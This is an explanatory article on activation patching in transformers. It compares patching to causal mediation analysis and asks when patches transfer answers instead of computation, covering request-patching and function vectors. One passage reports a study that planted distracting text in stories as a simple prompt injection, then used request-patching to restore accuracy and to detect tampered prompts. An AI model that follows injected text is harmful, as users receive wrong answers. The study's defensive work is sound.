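# When activation patching transfers the answer instead of the computation

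## Activation patching and mediation analysis

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves the internal state of one part, and then runs the network on a second input with the saved state in place of that part's own. If the output shifts towards what the first input produces, the researcher concludes that the part has a causal role. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does through its components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching and its derivatives as the de facto standard for ranking components and evaluating explanations. Other names for the method include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

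The reasoning behind activation patching comes from epidemiology. Epidemiologists often want to know how a treatment changes an outcome, not just whether it does, and they study this with mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference. A patching experiment is a mediation analysis on a network instead of a patient, so much of what epidemiologists have learned about the pitfalls of mediation analysis also applies to patching.

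### Inside a transformer

Almost all the experiments in this literature use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines these vectors one layer at a time. The resulting vectors, called activations, can be pictured as a grid with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Patching changes activations, which differ from input to input, but not the weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

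Each layer contains attention heads and a feedforward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. In GPT-type models, a head assigns weights only to the current position and earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

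Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Both add their output to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the rule for the state h at token position i and layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

The residual stream is the running total at a position. Layers only add to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it. Information can also bypass any particular head or MLP.

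A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to output. At the end, the model multiplies the last layer's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. This happens at every position, but the prediction for the next word of the text comes from the last one. So when a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of", it has to produce the answer at "of", and information it retrieved at "Colosseum" can affect that answer only if attention heads move it there.

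### One experiment, step by step

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate a patch on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. It takes three forward passes.

1. The source run. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. The target run. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome". This run supplies the baseline.
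3. The patched run. The model receives the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, on the last token of "Colosseum", the researcher swaps in the vector that the source run held at layer 20 on the word "Tower". The model then carries on without further interference.

The patched run outputs "Paris", but most of its computation is the same as in the baseline run about the Colosseum. The prompt is unchanged, the first 19 layers compute what they normally would, and the name's first three tokens keep their own vectors at every layer because information never flows back to earlier positions. Only the later layers at the patched position, and the later positions that attend to it, can differ from the baseline.

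A flip from one word to another is a crude measurement, because a patch may push the model a long way towards "Paris" without putting it on top. Researchers therefore use a graded metric, very often the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose (these numbers are invented) that it stands at +6 in the source run, −6 in the target run and +3 in the patched run. The usual way to report this is as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

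(patched − target) / (source − target) = (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 75%

Zero means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it fully transferred the source behaviour. The same fraction works for other metrics. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, applies it to the logit of the correct answer alone, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to the answer's probability.

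The choice of metric can change the apparent result. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference. The residual stream is a sum, and a component's contribution to that sum translates almost directly into a contribution to the logit difference. It translates less directly into probability, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's also removes the influence of components that favour city names in general. However, a patch that only damages the model tends to lower the logit of the answer favoured in the target run, which raises the difference even though nothing has made the source answer more likely. Examining the two logits separately reveals this.

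The choice of prompts matters at least as much, since patching can only detect what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on the Colosseum prompt. Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version finds those that respond to the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" finds those that select which attribute to recall. Patching misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, even if the model depends on them heavily.

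A researcher must also decide how much to replace. The Eiffel Tower patch replaced a whole residual-stream vector, including everything that 20 layers had accumulated at that position. Patching the output of a single head or MLP replaces only one of the terms that sum to such a vector. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and moving to smaller ones. In practice, researchers repeat the patch over all layers and positions and over many prompt pairs, because one patch in one pair supports only a claim about that site and that pair. Lincroft and colleagues note that their own example does not show that the information is only at that site, or that the site would matter for other prompts.

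### Denoising and noising

In most studies, the clean input produces the behaviour to be explained, and the corrupted input is a contrasting one that does not. Denoising means patching a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising means patching a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. If the behaviour of interest is answering "Paris", the Eiffel Tower experiment was an example of denoising.

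Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the model is running on the wrong input, while noising tests whether it is necessary when the rest is running on the right one, so the two can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies every part of this circuit, including the two word embeddings, because corrupting any one part loses the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already reflects both words. Restoring the head's output alone does not recover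 the answer, since the second word is still wrong.

The pattern reverses when components are redundant. Some models contain backup heads, which take over when the usual ones fail. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one changes little because the other can still supply it, while denoising either one restores it.

### The same experiment in a clinic

The standard illustration of mediation comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). A drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease or strengthens or weakens the drug's effect. If patients on the drug do better, part of the improvement may be due to the aspirin. The drug is the treatment (A), aspirin intake is the mediator (M), and the state of the disease is the outcome (Y).

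In this notation, a means taking the drug and a' means not taking it. Y(a) is the outcome for a given patient on the drug, and M(a) is the amount of aspirin that patient takes while on it, say two tablets a day. The patient takes no aspirin when off the drug, so M(a') is zero. Y(a,m) is the outcome if the patient takes the drug and someone fixes the aspirin intake at m. The notation is useful for combining one treatment with the aspirin intake from the other. Y(a,M(a')) is the outcome if the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it, which in this example is none. Y(a',M(a)) is the outcome with two tablets a day and no drug. When the treatment and the aspirin intake match, Y(a,M(a)) is the same as Y(a).

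Each term has a counterpart in patching.

| Mediation analysis | In the clinic | In a patching experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One patient | One pair of prompts |
| a | Taking the drug | The clean input |
| a' | Not taking it | The corrupted input |
| Mediator, M | Aspirin intake | The activation to be patched |
| Outcome, Y | State of the disease | The metric, such as the logit difference |
| Y(a) and Y(a') | Outcomes with and without the drug | The two unpatched runs |
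| Y(a,M(a')) | Drug, with the aspirin intake of a patient off the drug | The patched run in noising |
| Y(a',M(a)) | No drug, with the aspirin intake of a patient on it | The patched run in denoising |
| Bypass | Whatever the drug does other than through aspirin | Every path from input to output that avoids the patched activation |

Noising compares Y(a,M(a')) with Y(a), and denoising compares Y(a',M(a)) with Y(a'). Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that a transformer's residual stream carries information around every head and MLP by design, and that the bypass around a head also includes the other heads in its layer. When the patch replaces a whole residual-stream vector, as in the Eiffel Tower case, the bypass runs through the other token positions.

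Nobody can observe Y(a,M(a')) directly in an ordinary clinical trial. To give a treated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken untreated, a doctor would have to know that amount, which would mean testing the same patient twice, with and without the treatment. Pearl notes that this is rarely feasible. With a network, a researcher can run the same input as often as necessary and set any activation to any value. Epidemiologists have to infer the mixed outcomes under contested assumptions, but a researcher can compute them in a network with one more forward pass.

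### How the idea reached language models

Robins and Greenland (1992) set out the modern form of the problem in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They showed that adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, the usual practice at the time, can give biased answers, and that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate its direct effect from the effect that passes through the intermediate variable. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, credit the 1992 paper with the "pure direct effect", which is the effect a treatment would have had if it had not affected the intermediate variable.

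Pearl's paper followed in 2001 and addressed the indirect effect. A direct effect is easy to define by holding the intermediate variables fixed, but no variable can be held fixed to switch off the direct route, so the indirect effect had no agreed meaning outside linear models. Pearl's solution was to withhold the treatment while setting the mediator to the value it would have had under treatment. This works in nonlinear systems, so it can be applied to neural networks.

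In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the framework to language models to study gender bias, and compared a neuron to the aspirin in Pearl's example. Given "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their worked example assigned about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passed through a given neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set the neuron to the value it took under "man". They also patched attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and found that patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

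Two years later Meng and colleagues applied the same logic to factual recall, under the name causal tracing. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name in a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", rather than by using a second prompt. With the noise, the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and they then restored one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. From this and further experiments they formed a hypothesis about where the model stores facts. Researchers have since shifted from random noise toward contrasting prompts, partly because the noise sometimes fails to corrupt the run, but causal tracing is still in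 use in 2026.

The vocabulary of mediation is now used throughout the field. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) group interpretability research by the type of mediator studied: whole layers, individual neurons and heads, or directions in activation space that do not match any single neuron. They also caution that finding influential components does not amount to understanding a mechanism.

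### Computing or holding

Meng and colleagues found a second group of influential states, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, and called it unsurprising. The model forms its prediction only from the final state at that position. That state already contains the answer, so restoring it must restore the answer completely, whichever layers computed the answer.

Elsewhere in the network, it is harder to tell what a patch has moved. Before making the Eiffel Tower patch, Lincroft and colleagues inspected the layer-20 vector with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state to see which tokens it is closest to. The closest token was "France" and the third closest was "Paris". This readout is approximate and does not show how the later layers use the vector, but it suggests that the source run had already retrieved a good deal about the tower's location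 by layer 20. The output would be the same whether the patch moved a representation of the Eiffel Tower into the second run and the remaining layers looked up its city, or the patch moved "Paris" itself and the remaining layers only passed it on.

When a patch restores the answer, that alone doesn't show whether the patched part was computing the answer or only holding it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines this problem with prompts about three boxes, in which an instruction to swap comes before the question. The model might update its record of the boxes as soon as it has processed the instruction, or only when it reaches the question. Comparing patches at the full stop after the instruction with patches at the point where the answer appears suggested that the model mostly does the latter. Information about the swap was present early,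 but the model resolved most of it at the question. A strong result at the answer position alone would not have settled this, because a state there has a large effect whether the model works out the answer at that point or merely delivers it.

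## What a patched state can carry

Both runs in a patching experiment use the same weights, so whatever adds numbers or looks up facts in the source run also operates in the target run. A patch can therefore move only the inputs or outputs of the mechanism, meaning the weights and operations that turn one internal state into the next. To test the mechanism itself, researchers have to intervene on the weights.

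In a task with several steps, a state may hold a copied input, an instruction, an intermediate value or the answer itself. A copied input is a piece of the prompt that attention heads have moved unchanged to another position. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) found a digit from the question still present at the prompt's last token in all four language models tested, and in one of them even a colour word from an irrelevant sentence. An instruction specifies what to do, such as subtracting or naming a capital city. An intermediate value is a result the model forms on the way to its answer, such as a subtotal.

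One residual-stream vector can hold several kinds of information at once. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, cautions that replacing a whole residual state may transfer its meaning along with the stage the computation has reached and other contextual information. It judges whether a patch succeeded by checking that the output matches the specific computation the transferred content predicts, because a patch that merely damages the model also changes the output.

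### A worked example

Arithmetic makes such predictions easy to write down. Suppose a model can answer both of these prompts:

- Source: (9 − 2) × 3 = 21
- Target: (8 + 5) × 6 = 78

A researcher copies one state from the source run into the target run and reads the output. The two prompts have different numbers and a different sign in the brackets, so each thing the state could carry leads to a different answer.

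| What the state carries | What the target run then works out | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | (8 + 5) × 6 | 78 |
| The first operand, 9 | (9 + 5) × 6 | 84 |
| The minus sign | (8 − 5) × 6 | 18 |
| The subtotal, 7 | 7 × 6 | 42 |
| The answer, 21 | Nothing | 21 |

An output of 84 or 18 means that the target run did all the arithmetic itself, using a patched-in number or sign. An output of 42 means that it did only the multiplication, and 21 means that none of its own arithmetic affected the output. Mixtures produce other outputs. For example, a state that carries both the 9 and the minus sign gives (9 − 5) × 6 = 24.

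Even with this design, the output does not always show whether the source run had already combined the parts of the calculation that the patch transferred. A state that holds 9, the minus sign and 2 separately, with the subtraction still to come, also produces 42. Likewise, a state that holds 7 and 3 but has not yet multiplied them produces 21. Further tests are needed to distinguish a subtotal that the model has formed but never written from the separate parts of that subtotal.

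The usual logit difference can also be misleading, because it compares only the two original answers, 21 and 78. If the patch carries the minus sign, the model moves towards 18 and the logit of 78 falls, so the researcher would record partial recovery of the source behaviour. To see what the patch carried, the researcher also has to track the logits of 84, 18 and 42.

Many patching experiments use a pair more like this one:

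- Source: (9 + 5) × 6 = 84
- Target: (8 + 5) × 6 = 78

The output is 84 whether the state carries the operand 9, the subtotal 14, or the answer itself, because (9 + 5) × 6 = 14 × 6 = 84. Researchers have a good reason to choose pairs that differ in a single operand, since this keeps the other inputs constant. But every value computed from that operand also differs, and transferring any of these values will produce the source answer in the target run.

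The Eiffel Tower experiment has the same weakness, because both prompts ask for a city. Changing the target prompt to "The Colosseum is in the country of" would separate the landmark from its location. The patched model should then answer "France" if the state carries the landmark, "Rome" if it carries the request for a city, and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

In a more extreme case, the source and the target contain the same question. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave two models school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In the source run the model wrote out its reasoning, and in the target run the prompt told it to give only the final answer. The researchers then replaced the state at the last position of the target prompt with the state of a single token from the written reasoning, at the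 same layer, and let the model continue. When answering directly without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, sometimes even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer.

The 99.5% is less striking than it looks because each problem allowed many attempts. Patching a 100-token chain at about half of the model's 32 layers gives about 1,600 attempts, and no group of layers had a success rate above about a third. The larger problem is that, when the question is the same, a patched state should produce the same output whether it carries an operand, a plan, a subtotal or the final answer. When the states behind successful patches were replaced with random vectors of equal length, only 20.7% of those patches still worked. Disruption alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, but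 this test does not identify what the states carried.

Other results in the same study suggest that the patches carried instructions. In Llama, patches taken from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for patches taken from the results of arithmetic steps. Tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than tokens from the last quarter, where one would expect the answer. Patches from words also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, despite the instruction not to. Many of these patches may plausibly have carried something like "work through this in steps", after which the model solved the problem from scratch using the question in its prompt. A target run with a different question would test this.

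### When full recovery is guaranteed

For some patches, the output is certain before anyone runs the experiment. As in the clinical example, Y(x,m) is the output for input x with the patched state fixed at m. If there is no bypass around that state, the input can affect the output only through m, so Y(x,m) = g(m), where g stands for whatever the remaining layers do. Denoising then gives

Y(a',M(a)) = g(M(a)) = Y(a,M(a)) = Y(a)

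The last step holds because M(a) is the state's value in the clean run. Recovery is therefore 100%, regardless of what the state contains or which component wrote it. The same argument for noising gives Y(a,M(a')) = Y(a').

For example, replacing the vectors at every position before the first layer restores the source behaviour completely, because it has the same effect as typing in the source prompt. At that point no layer has computed anything, and the state holds only copied inputs. Replacing every position at layer 10 or layer 30 also gives full recovery, because it too has the same effect as running the source prompt.

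Patches at a single position reach this condition gradually. For the last position of a prompt, the bypass consists of whatever later attention heads bring in from earlier positions. It shrinks with each layer and is empty after the last one. It often stops affecting the answer well before that, because the last position already contains the necessary information. Sweeps through the layers therefore tend to show recovery rising to 100% and staying there. The layer where the rise ends shows when the last position no longer depends on the rest of the prompt, but the complete recovery at later layers follows from the architecture.

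A partial result has the same structure. The shortfall from full recovery is

1 − recovery = (Y(a) − Y(a',M(a))) / (Y(a) − Y(a'))

Both terms in the numerator come from runs in which the state has the value M(a), and only the input differs. So the numerator measures the input's effect on the output through the bypass. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where recovery was 75%, the missing quarter is the effect of having the Colosseum in the prompt with the patched state held fixed. A high denoising score can mean that the component has a large effect on the output, or that the rest of the target run has little left to contribute.

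If two tablets of aspirin without the drug helped a patient as much as the drug did, doctors would learn that the drug's benefit passes through aspirin, which they could not have known from the patient's anatomy. In a transformer, full recovery from patching the final state at the last position is not a discovery, because the architecture guarantees it: the model computes its output at that position from that state alone.

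A late state patched in by mistake can easily be misread as a finding. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes patching the residual stream from runs with correct answers into runs with incorrect ones, one layer at a time. In StableLM-2, whose code organises its layers differently, a programming error made the patch insert a nearly final state at every layer. Recovery was uniform across the layers and above 100%, even at the first layer, where a correct patch could not have supplied the computation that produces the answer. The study treated this as evidence of an invalid patch and drew no conclusion about location, but a milder error would have been harder to notice.

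Answer transfer occurs when a patch changes the output because the patched state already contains the source run's answer. It likely explains strong effects in late layers, but full recovery alone does not establish it. Patching the embeddings in the earlier example also gave full recovery, even though the model had not yet computed an answer at that point.

### From "restores" to "computes"

People often infer where a computation happens from a successful patch, usually without spelling out the argument. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, introduces its method with the words "We localize computation with activation patching", and its patch copies the whole residual-stream vector at the last token. In *Week 5*, a Northeastern University course page on causal localisation, students are asked to use causal tracing to find where a model's understanding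 of puns "is actually computed".

1. Copying the state at a site from the source run into the target run restores the source behaviour.
2. The researcher changed nothing else, so the copied state caused the change in output.
3. That state therefore holds something which, together with the rest of the target run, is enough to produce the behaviour.
4. The component at a site computes whatever the site holds.
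5. Therefore, the component at this site computes the behaviour.

The experiment establishes the observation in step 1. Step 2 holds because the researcher controls the whole system and can repeat the run exactly, and step 3 follows from it. Step 4 fails, and the experiment does not support it.

Activation patching can transfer the answer instead of the computation because the patched site can hold what other components computed. Patching the residual stream at layer 20, for example, also moves whatever earlier layers wrote there. Narrowing the patch to the output of a single head or MLP helps, since that component did write the output. But a head can simply copy the answer to the last position from an earlier position, where an MLP had retrieved it.

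Computation can also happen after the patch. If the patched state carries the operand 9 and the output changes to 84, the model does both the addition and the multiplication later. In the arithmetic example, the outputs would show only how much arithmetic remained after the patch, not that the patched component had done any.

Many researchers do not need step 4, which is a good defence of patching against this criticism. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to support the claim that information about the landmark is available at a certain layer and position, in a form that later layers use. Patching is better evidence for this claim than reading the information out with a trained classifier, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The Northeastern course page also gives this more modest interpretation, in which a component whose patch changes the answer "causally mediates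 the difference". For someone who wants to monitor or alter a model's behaviour, knowing where information is available may be enough.

A series of patches can support stronger conclusions than any one patch. If patching at layer 14 transfers nothing and patching at layer 15 transfers an instruction, then something changed at that position between the two layers. The instruction may have formed there or been copied from another position, and the researcher still has to determine which. But there are far fewer possible explanations, particularly if the prompts are chosen so that each thing the state might carry would produce a different output.

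### Request-patching

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, designed an experiment of this kind for retrieval tasks, in which a model has to find a requested piece of information. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in six areas: question answering, translation, factual recall, tracking the values of variables, completing repeated patterns, and choosing program variables of the right type. Each prompt consists of a context C and a request R, and the correct answer, R(C), is a single token. In a typical prompt, the context is a short story about a veterinarian called Christopher in Valencia, the request is for the city, and R(C) is "Valencia".

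Every request in a task also makes sense for every context in that task. This allows the researchers to combine the request from one prompt with the context from another and know in advance what the answer should be. Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in the Valencia story, and the target prompt asks for the name of the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. With 1 for the source and 2 for the target, there are three outcomes to look for:

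- R2(C2) = "Bob", if the patch carries nothing that matters
- R1(C2) = "Paris", if it carries the request
- R1(C1) = "Valencia", if it carries the answer

They tested 18 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. For each combination, they replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random pairs of prompts. They measured the probability of each outcome relative to the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer.

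All three outcomes appeared in Pythia-2.8b on question answering, at different depths. Patches before layer 13 left the target's answer unchanged. Patches after layer 27 produced the source's answer with more than 80% of the normal probability, which Variengien and Winsor describe as equivalent to hard-coding the model's output. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model apply the source's request to the target's story, an effect they call request-patching. The model did this as accurately as it answers ordinary questions.

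In the middle result, the patched state must have carried the request, and the later layers must have looked up the answer in the target's context. This cannot be answer transfer, because the source run never contained the story about Bob, so no state in it could hold "Paris" as an answer. In the arithmetic example, the equivalent result is 18, which comes from applying the minus sign to the target's own numbers.

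The effect was widespread, with the best layer giving R1(C2) at least 70% of the normal probability in 98 of the 106 combinations. It also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state seems to represent the question's meaning more than its wording or position. The main exception was larger models completing repeated patterns of random letters. Variengien and Winsor suggest that this task is so simple that large models process the request and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers, which would leave no layer where the request has been processed but retrieval has not begun.

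They also checked whether the late layers were behaving normally after the patch. The patched run combines the target's story with the source's question, which no single prompt had done, so it might have reached the right answer by an unusual route. To test this, they wrote reference prompts that contained both the story and the question, and compared the two cases in Pythia-2.8b. After the patch, the attention heads attended on average 7% less to the correct token and contributed 11% less to its score than on the reference prompts, while the MLPs contributed about 5% more. This is good evidence that the late layers were doing their usual work, although it comes from one model and one type of question.

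The same case study calls the division between reading the request and retrieving the answer "modular", but its results give reason for caution about that word. The division is clear between groups of layers but not between components. On average, only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer were the same from one prompt to another. Some heads helped retrieve the answer only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco or Valencia. Patching the whole residual stream could not have revealed this variation among components.

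The success of request-patching jumps from zero to its maximum between layers 14 and 15, but this does not mean that layer 15 works out what the question is asking. Variengien and Winsor think it unlikely that a single layer turns the words of a question into a request. They suspect that most of that work happens at the positions of the question, and that attention then moves the result to the last position. Here, too, the sharp rise in the patching curve probably marks the result's arrival at that position.

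Variengien and Winsor summarise the evidence with a score for the two-step account, in which the model first processes the request and then retrieves the answer. The score averages how often the early, middle and late patches give the predicted output, and it exceeds 85% of the models' normal accuracy in 91 of the 106 combinations. But late patches overwrite the answer almost by necessity, and sufficiently early ones change nothing. Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that stricter thresholds for choosing the early and late layers would raise the score by moving those layers towards the ends of the network, where the predictions become trivial. The middle patch should therefore count most as evidence, because its prediction could have failed.

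Request-patching also has a practical use that doesn't require knowing where the model computed the request. Variengien and Winsor inserted distracting text into stories to make the models name the wrong city, a simple form of prompt injection. They then patched in the request from one trusted prompt. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b and from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m, each tested with the distractor that affected it most. The city in the trusted prompt was never a possible answer to the other prompts, so transferring the answer instead of the request would have lowered accuracy.

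When the researchers made the distractor and the story name the same city, the results were ambiguous again because the models gave the right answer whichever text they followed, and applying the trusted request could not change it. In Pythia-12b, the reverse patch, from the suspect prompt into the trusted one, broke the trusted answer 81.5% of the time when the cities differed but 29% of the time when they matched. The researchers could not tell whether the rate was lower because their detector was failing or because the model had switched to answering the question properly.

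### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) also found states that carry instructions, but in a different setting. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it continues with "dirty", though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for an internal state that represents the task itself.

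In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models," Todd et al. began with many prompts that demonstrated the same task with different words, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in the averages one head at a time. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the 10 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer, on average across tasks, and added their average outputs together. This sum is a function vector, which a researcher adds to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt without removing what is already there.

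This procedure makes it unlikely that the vector works by carrying an answer. It averages over prompts with different answers, so any particular answer should leave only a weak trace, and the tests use new words. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures are averages over six tasks and include only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave the opposite of x without the antonym vector, but did so 67.7% of the time with it.

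A vector might still work by favouring a whole class of answers. The one for capital cities looks as if it could, since the logit lens decodes it into "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test this, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that decode into the same words with the same probabilities. For antonyms, a vector that matched the top 100 words produced the right answer only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Matching the entire vocabulary raised this to 39.6%. For translation into French, matching the entire vocabulary recovered nearly all of the original's accuracy (42.0% against 44.7%), but for capitals it reached only 29.0%, against 83.2%. The evidence that the original vector does more than favour certain words is therefore much stronger for capitals than for French translation.

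A single vector v cannot produce antonyms by shifting each word's representation straight to that of its opposite. If it did, then big + v = small and, since the relation holds in both directions, small + v = big. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. A single vector that produces both answers must be triggering some further computation that takes the word into account.

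Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers. Adding them in the last layers does almost nothing, because an instruction needs later layers to carry it out. A state that holds the answer should still determine the output when patched into the last layer. A sweep over layers is therefore a useful test of whether a state holds an instruction or an answer, provided the researcher looks at where the effect disappears as well as where it is strongest.

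*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a similar control to patching. It also patches from a second source prompt that follows the same rule and has the same number of examples, but contains entirely different tokens. If this patch still restores the behaviour, what it carries cannot depend on the particular tokens, so it cannot be a copied input or an answer. The control needs only one more source run for each pair of prompts.

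Later studies suggest that a function vector may not represent the task in general. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors both from examples and from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Both kinds improved performance but came from mostly different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only 4 were the same in the Llama 3.1 8B models and 7 in the Llama 3.2 3B models.

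Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same concept point in almost unrelated directions when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from English prompts made "sweet" more likely as a response to "salty". The vector from French prompts favoured fragments of French words instead, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. When they chose heads by how consistently they represented a concept across formats, they got a largely different set, whose vectors had smaller effects but transferred better between formats. A patch that carries an instruction about what to do may therefore also carry a good deal about how to answer.

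*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) obtains the vectors without a patching search, from how far each head departs from its average behaviour. This method needs only one forward pass per prompt and no contrasting prompts.

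The most direct way to check whether a patched state carries the answer is to look for the answer in it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using a simpler recipe that takes the difference between average states with and without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector produced correct answers even though the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer of the run without the vector. Even vectors that produced correct answers more than 90% of the time translated into incoherent lists of words, and Nadaf concludes that they encode instructions. However, a more flexible decoder found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so the logit lens can miss an answer that is present. The vector's effect on the intermediate layers also varied between models. In Mistral, adding the vector often made the answer readable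 in those layers. In Llama and Gemma, the layers looked almost unchanged through the logit lens on the tasks where it had found nothing, although the models' answers improved just as much.

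## Controlled and natural effects

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different scores because they measure different causal effects. Mediation analysis has separate names for these effects, and a model small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ.

### One model, four runs

Suppose a network's output depends on a component M and on its bypass B, which stands for everything the input does by other routes:

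Y = M + B + 2MB

M and B are both 1 on the clean input a and both 0 on the corrupted input a'. The interaction term 2MB adds to the output only when M and B are both 1. A patch can set M independently of the input, so there are four possible runs.

| | M as in the corrupted run (0) | M as in the clean run (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input (B = 0) | Y(a') = 0 | Y(a',M(a)) = 1 |
| Clean input (B = 1) | Y(a,M(a')) = 1 | Y(a) = 4 |

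Every effect in this section is a difference between runs like these.

| Effect | Definition | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a') | How much does changing the input change the output? | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a',M(a)) − Y(a') | How much would the output change if only the mediator responded to the new input? | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a,M(a')) | How much of the change would disappear if the mediator did not respond? | 3 |
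| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a,M(a')) − Y(a') | How much would the output change if only the bypass responded? | 1 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(a) − Y(a',M(a)) | How much of the change would disappear if the bypass did not respond? | 3 |
| Interaction effect (INT) | NIE − PIE | How much of the change requires both to respond? | 2 |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(a,m) − Y(a',m) | How much does changing the input change the output while the mediator stays at m? | 1 at m = 0, 3 at m = 1 |

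The pure and total direct effects are both natural direct effects, but the phrase "natural direct effect" on its own usually means the pure one.

The total effect is the sum of three parts:

TE = PIE + PDE + INT = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4

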